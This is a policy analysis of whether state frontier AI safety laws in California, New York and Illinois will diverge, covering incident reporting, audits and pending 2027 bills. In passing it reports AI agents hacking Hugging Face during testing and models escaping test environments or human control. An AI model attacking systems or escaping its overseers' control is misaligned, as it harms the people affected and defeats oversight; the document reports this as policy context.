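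Researchers have studied the benefits of breach disclosure laws more than the cost of their differences. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted a law, using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average, even though they were never uniform. The study didn't test whether a single federal law would have done better or cost less.

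### Consumer privacy

California was again the first state to pass a comprehensive privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of June 2018. It gave people the right to see and delete the data companies hold on them and to stop companies from selling it. Some companies voluntarily extended those rights beyond California. In November 2019, Microsoft said it would apply the law's core rights to customers throughout the United States.

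Other legislatures did not copy California's consumer privacy law. Virginia became the second state to pass a comprehensive one in March 2021, 32 months after California. Its law excludes data on employees, and only the attorney general can enforce it. California later covered employees and set up a dedicated privacy agency, and it lets people sue over some data breaches. But Virginia is stricter about sensitive data such as health information. It requires companies to get consent before using such data, while California lets people limit its use afterward.

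Most later states started from Virginia's model, though some changed it considerably. Maryland, for example, banned the sale of sensitive data. By the end of 2024, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's narrower one. No other state passed one in 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new acts in Alabama and Oklahoma, which bring the total to at least 21 after eight years.

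Virginia's legislators took much of their design from a bill that had failed repeatedly in Washington State. A rival template can therefore spread even if it fails in the state where it was first written, so Utah's failed frontier bill could still serve as a model for other states.

The best-known estimate of what the differences cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants a single federal privacy law. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) projected that fifty state laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Only three states had comprehensive laws at the time, so the estimate could not reflect the effect of most later states copying Virginia's law. A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general put the initial cost of complying with California's law at up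 to $55 billion, but that figure covers a single demanding law, not the extra cost of having many.

Copying a lenient template also leaves consumers with weaker protection. In 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, two advocacy groups, graded 19 state privacy laws and gave nearly half of them an F and none an A. Both groups favor strict laws, and their grades reflect that. Still, state laws can be uniform without protecting people strongly, as New York's amendment of its frontier law also showed.

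### How frontier law differs

Breach and privacy laws apply to thousands of businesses, from banks to clothing retailers, while the heaviest duties in frontier AI laws apply to perhaps five to eight developers. Legislators can negotiate with most of those developers together, as Illinois senators nearly did in their talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Colorado's governor, by contrast, needed a work group that included hospitals and school districts. Having fewer companies involved makes agreement easier but gives each one more influence over the result.

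Companies can tailor a breach letter or a chatbot reminder to the user's state, which lets different state rules coexist. A frontier developer can't easily tailor a model or a framework by state, so a real conflict between state laws would be harder for it to work around than for almost any company in the older fields.

High numerical thresholds help states agree, because a legislator can copy a number exactly but is more likely to redefine a term like "companion chatbot". The same thresholds may slow the laws' spread, because most legislators have no frontier developer in their districts and few constituents who have been harmed by a frontier model. The victims of the ChoicePoint data breach lived all over the country, which gave legislators everywhere a reason to act. A serious AI incident might give them a similar reason to pass frontier AI laws.

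### What fourteen months can show

| Field | First state law | Second state | States after 14 months | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | California, September 2002 | 2005 | 1 | 50 by March 2018 |
| Comprehensive privacy | California, June 2018 | Virginia, March 2021 | 1 | At least 21 in 2026 |
| High-risk AI | Colorado, May 2024 | None | 1 | Colorado replaced it in May 2026 |
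| Companion chatbots | New York, May 2025 | California, October 2025 | At least 11 | California and New York added stricter rules in fall 2026 |
| Frontier AI | California, September 2025 | New York, December 2025 | 3 | None yet |

By this measure, frontier AI laws have spread quickly. Three states already have one, while only one state had a breach law and only one had a privacy law when those kinds of law were the same age. Today's low count is therefore weak evidence of how many states will eventually pass a frontier AI law. Dismissing the fifty-state warning about breach laws in late 2003 would have been a mistake, because all fifty states eventually passed one.

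These comparisons probably exaggerate how widely frontier AI laws will spread, because people remember the California laws that other states copied. Oregon quickly followed California's 2018 law on the security of internet-connected devices, but few other states did. Frontier AI laws could remain limited to three or four states for years, which would not be unusual.

The similarity of the texts is stronger evidence of convergence than the number of laws. Virginia could have copied California's privacy law but chose another design, which most later states preferred. New York and Illinois based their frontier laws on California's, and New York gave up a different text to do so. The next state to act has three similar laws to copy and no enacted alternative. That makes a split like the one in privacy less likely, but it is too early to rule one out. If a rival frontier law took as long to follow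 California's as Virginia's privacy law did, it would arrive in about May 2028.

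## What could pull the state laws apart

The three laws match because legislators copied one another, and nothing requires them to keep doing so. On December 7, 2026, the day California's new legislators took office, several of them introduced bills that would rewrite the text New York and Illinois had borrowed. Officials and judges could also make the laws diverge, though more slowly, by applying the same text differently.

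### The same words in different hands

In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues listed some early choices California faces in implementing SB 53: which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort information about incidents. From January 2027, officials in New York and Illinois will face much the same choices under laws with nearly the same wording, but they are free to decide differently.

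The state laws are most likely to diverge over what counts as a critical safety incident. During 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while the company was testing them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page introducing her new bill, that it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met the threshold for a report to the state. A hack that physically harms nobody will usually count only if the model dangerously deceived its own developer. Officials could disagree about whether a break-in during a test fits that description, since some might see only a badly secured test in which the model deceived nobody.

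If New York read the definition broadly and California narrowly, a developer could still satisfy both by reporting every doubtful case to everyone, so California's requirement would be nested within New York's. The states may differ more in how they follow up on reports. The financial regulator that receives New York's reports is used to examining companies' records and asking follow-up questions, while the emergency agencies in California and Illinois may mainly want to know whether anyone is in danger. New York could use its rulemaking power to turn habitual requests for more information into a requirement.

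States could also disagree about how much detail a developer's framework needs. If a developer writes that it "tests models for cyberattack risk before release", California might accept that sentence, while New York, whose act says "in detail", might want the names of the tests and the scores that would stop a release.

Courts could also pull the laws apart, though more slowly. Each state's courts have the last word on its own statutes, so a California ruling would not bind a court in Illinois. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But White describes the suit separately from the monitoring of SB 53 by Bonta's office, so the case may settle little about the wording the state laws share.

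Some factors favor consistency between the states. California will have a year's head start, and officials elsewhere can follow its practice. The people involved also overlap. One of the Carnegie study's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers is at OpenAI. Differences of interpretation will probably mean some extra correspondence and longer documents for developers, but not separate safety programs.

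### California's two auditing laws

California added two auditing laws in September 2026, and neither makes a developer hire an auditor.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets California designate *independent verification organizations*, expert private bodies that review AI systems for safety risks and recommend fixes. The legislature approved it on August 31, and according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), it became law on September 9. In a statement that MLex (2026) published, McNerney said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. Participation is voluntary, but companies have an incentive to take part because a review is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. That is a much smaller reward than the near-immunity that Illinois's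 failed SB 3444 offered for publishing a plan.

McNerney's bill earlier looked more ambitious. As late as July, its title referred to a state AI "Standards and Safety Commission", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The enacted law instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department.

Moses reports that from 2029, AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry and meet standards on independence and reporting.

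Governor Newsom then ordered the agency to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, set a deadline of May 1, 2027 for publishing the criteria that verification organizations must meet. The bill had given the agency until January 1, 2028 to act, according to the digest reproduced by CalMatters. The order also required the agency to finish the groundwork for the auditor registry by December 1, 2027.

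Illinois took the opposite order, requiring large developers to pay for a yearly audit from 2028 although hardly anyone has experience doing one. California is working out who is qualified but doesn't require companies to hire them. The two approaches could complement each other fairly well. If the agency meets its May deadline, developers will have about eight months to find a California-approved organization before the Illinois duty begins. The services would still differ, because the Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while California's organizations are supposed to look for risks in the systems.

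Even a strict confidentiality rule for auditors would not force them to break one state's law to obey the other's, because Illinois requires the developer, not the auditor, to publish the redacted audit report. An earlier version of AB 1405 contained a confidentiality rule, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. It listed the cases in which an auditor could reveal a client's information, such as a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry.

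### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for advice on four possible changes to California's AI safety laws:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
- having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control.

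LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The answers came out on November 18 and went beyond what had been asked. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It should also have the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

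State-set standards would depart most from the template the three laws share. Those laws avoid conflict largely because they let developers choose their own safeguards. If states chose the safeguards instead, two states could require different ones.

Some safety advocates had wanted this all along. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 was hard to update, and that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The 2025 California Report had been more cautious, but Newsom's office now cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

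### AB 1 would move the shared thresholds

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, revises SB 53. It keeps the published frameworks and incident reports and adds to them. The table uses her summary of the bill, except for the computing threshold, which comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the bill text.

| Provision | The three laws now | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 |
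| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | 24 hours |
| Warning when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Incidents covered | Mostly those in which someone has been harmed | Also losses of control like those of summer 2026 |
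| Risk assessment | Describe the method, summarize the results | Must assess each frontier model before internal use and release |
| Outside oversight | Yearly audit, in Illinois only | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The new deadlines would be nested. If engineers discovered an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the report to California would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and a copy sent to New York and Illinois at the same time would arrive two days before their deadlines. If lives were in danger, the engineers would have until 10 a.m. that Monday to warn an authority.

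Changing the thresholds would matter more, because that is where the three laws match most closely. New York dropped a spending test to match California's revenue test, and now California may adopt a spending test. A young lab that spends $300 million a year on frontier research but sells very little would then be a large developer in California but not in the other two states. A company with high revenue and a small research budget could be a large developer in the other two states but not in California, though few companies train frontier models cheaply.

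Lowering the computing threshold would also match California's law to the European Union's, which already uses 10^25 operations, but separate it from New York's and Illinois's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as a frontier model only in California among the three states, which would be the first real difference in scope between their laws. The change would matter little to OpenAI or Google, which would be covered everywhere anyway. It would mainly affect companies that are smaller or slightly behind. In *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, Washenko (2026) likewise expects the bill to reach more companies.

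AB 1 has a good chance of passing in some form. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, the Assembly speaker is a co-author, and Bonta is a formal co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January, as Newsroom America reported in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. California laws usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that an earlier start normally needs a two-thirds vote. AB 1 would therefore most likely take effect on January 1, 2028, the same day the Illinois audit duty begins.

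### SB 27 would leave the template behind

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has a different aim. Its author, State Senator Josh Becker, wants to slow the most advanced AI development. According to White, frontier developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of models and require companies to do more research on risk.

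Mowshowitz found harder limits in the bill, including caps on the share of computing power that goes to AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. The state could later limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away, but writes that he would not have endorsed it a year ago, for fear that officials would carry it out badly.

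Other bills would go further still. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the session, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. These bills have only been introduced, and most introduced bills fail.

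Even SB 27 would not put California in conflict with New York's or Illinois's current laws. Neither state requires developers to move fast, so a company could obey California's cap on research speed without breaking any other state's law. In practice, though, the cap would apply nationwide. Critics could hardly call that a patchwork, but it would give the strictest state the power the White House feared. The argument that states are intruding on interstate commerce would also be stronger against a cap on research than against a duty to publish a document. Moses expects federal resistance to any binding requirement and notes that the Justice Department's AI task force is already targeting California's laws.

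A true conflict is more likely to come from emergency orders than from statutes. Suppose two states could issue such orders, as AB 1 would let California do, and a developer found a flaw that let attackers take over its model. One state might order the developer to disclose the flaw at once so that users could protect themselves, while the other might order it to keep the flaw secret until engineers had fixed it. So far, only California is considering this power.

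### Where other states might follow

The Massachusetts Senate's frontier provisions are closer to AB 1 than any other existing bill outside California, but they are still stalled in conference. Utah's bill may return in 2027, and New York's legislators could revive the stricter text of the RAISE bill they passed in 2025.

Illinois legislators are the most likely to hear the arguments for AB 1 early, because the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois law, is co-sponsoring the California bill. Support from large developers seems to have kept the audit requirement in the Illinois law, so their position on AB 1 will matter too. Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI employees who favor AB 1, but they were speaking for themselves.

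A patchwork could most easily form around outside review. In Illinois, auditors picked by the developer will check its promises once a year. The Massachusetts Senate wants repeated outside evaluations of the models, and California's AB 1 would put state-picked evaluators inside the company. A developer could comply with all three, but three teams might ask it for the same logs on different schedules. Illinois law requires the company to *retain* its auditor, so an evaluator assigned by California might not count. None of the three enacted laws has a clause accepting compliance with another state's rules instead.

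### What Congress might override

The main House proposal in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June. According to Kelley, it would write existing federal programs into law and allow the federal government to preempt state AI laws for three years. A temporary override is poorly suited to frontier laws. If Congress passed such an override in the spring of 2027 and it covered the three statutes, it would last until the spring of 2030, past the first two years of Illinois audits. Developers would have to decide whether to maintain programs that state law might require again later. Most would probably maintain them, since Europe would still require much of the same work.

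The draft has not become law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the draft's backers would have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

A federal standard can be a *floor*, which lets states demand more, or a *ceiling*, which doesn't. Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. A floor would extend the shared template to every state but leave California free to add SB 27, so it would do little for companies worried about the strictest state. A ceiling would end the differences between states, at whatever level of strictness Congress chose.

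The National Governors Association took a position on November 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the association wants the federal government to address national and international risks as companies develop AI, and states to protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The association also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and federal and state rules that do not duplicate or conflict with each other.

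This division is awkward for California, New York and Illinois. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model is a very clear case of a national risk in AI development, so the governors' plan would seem to leave the subject of all three laws to the federal government. The four governors who lead the council behind the plan are from Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, which have no frontier statutes to lose. But they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. They also support outside reviews, a position closer to what Illinois requires than to SB 53 as it stands. Two of the four are Democrats and two are Republicans, including Spencer Cox of Utah, where the White House had opposed a frontier bill nine months earlier.

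### Signs to watch for

State laws could become stricter without becoming a patchwork. If California tightened its rules and the other states matched them, the standard would be higher but still common, much as happened with car exhaust. These events should help distinguish a patchwork from a stricter common standard.

| When | Sign of a rising common standard | Sign of a patchwork |
|---|---|---|
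| From January 1, 2027 | The three states accept the same incident report and the same framework | Each issues its own form and asks for different details |
| By January 5, 2027 | Massachusetts adopts the shared thresholds, with reviews that an Illinois auditor could also carry out | It adopts reviews that need a separate team and schedule |
| After May 1, 2027 | Developers use organizations approved in California for their Illinois audits | Each state insists on its own approved list |
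| During the 2027 sessions | If California moves its thresholds, New York and Illinois follow within a session or two | The thresholds stay apart, or another state writes a third set |
| After the first serious incident under all three laws | Officials agree on whether it was reportable | The same event is reportable in one state and not in another |
| At any time | Developers keep one safety program and release models everywhere | They publish separate frameworks or withhold models from a state |

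Separate forms would be a nuisance, but a developer withholding a model from one state because of its frontier law would be much stronger evidence of a patchwork, since critics have always said that state rules would interfere with the product itself. Changes to the thresholds may be the earliest warning, because California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and AB 1 already proposes new definitions.
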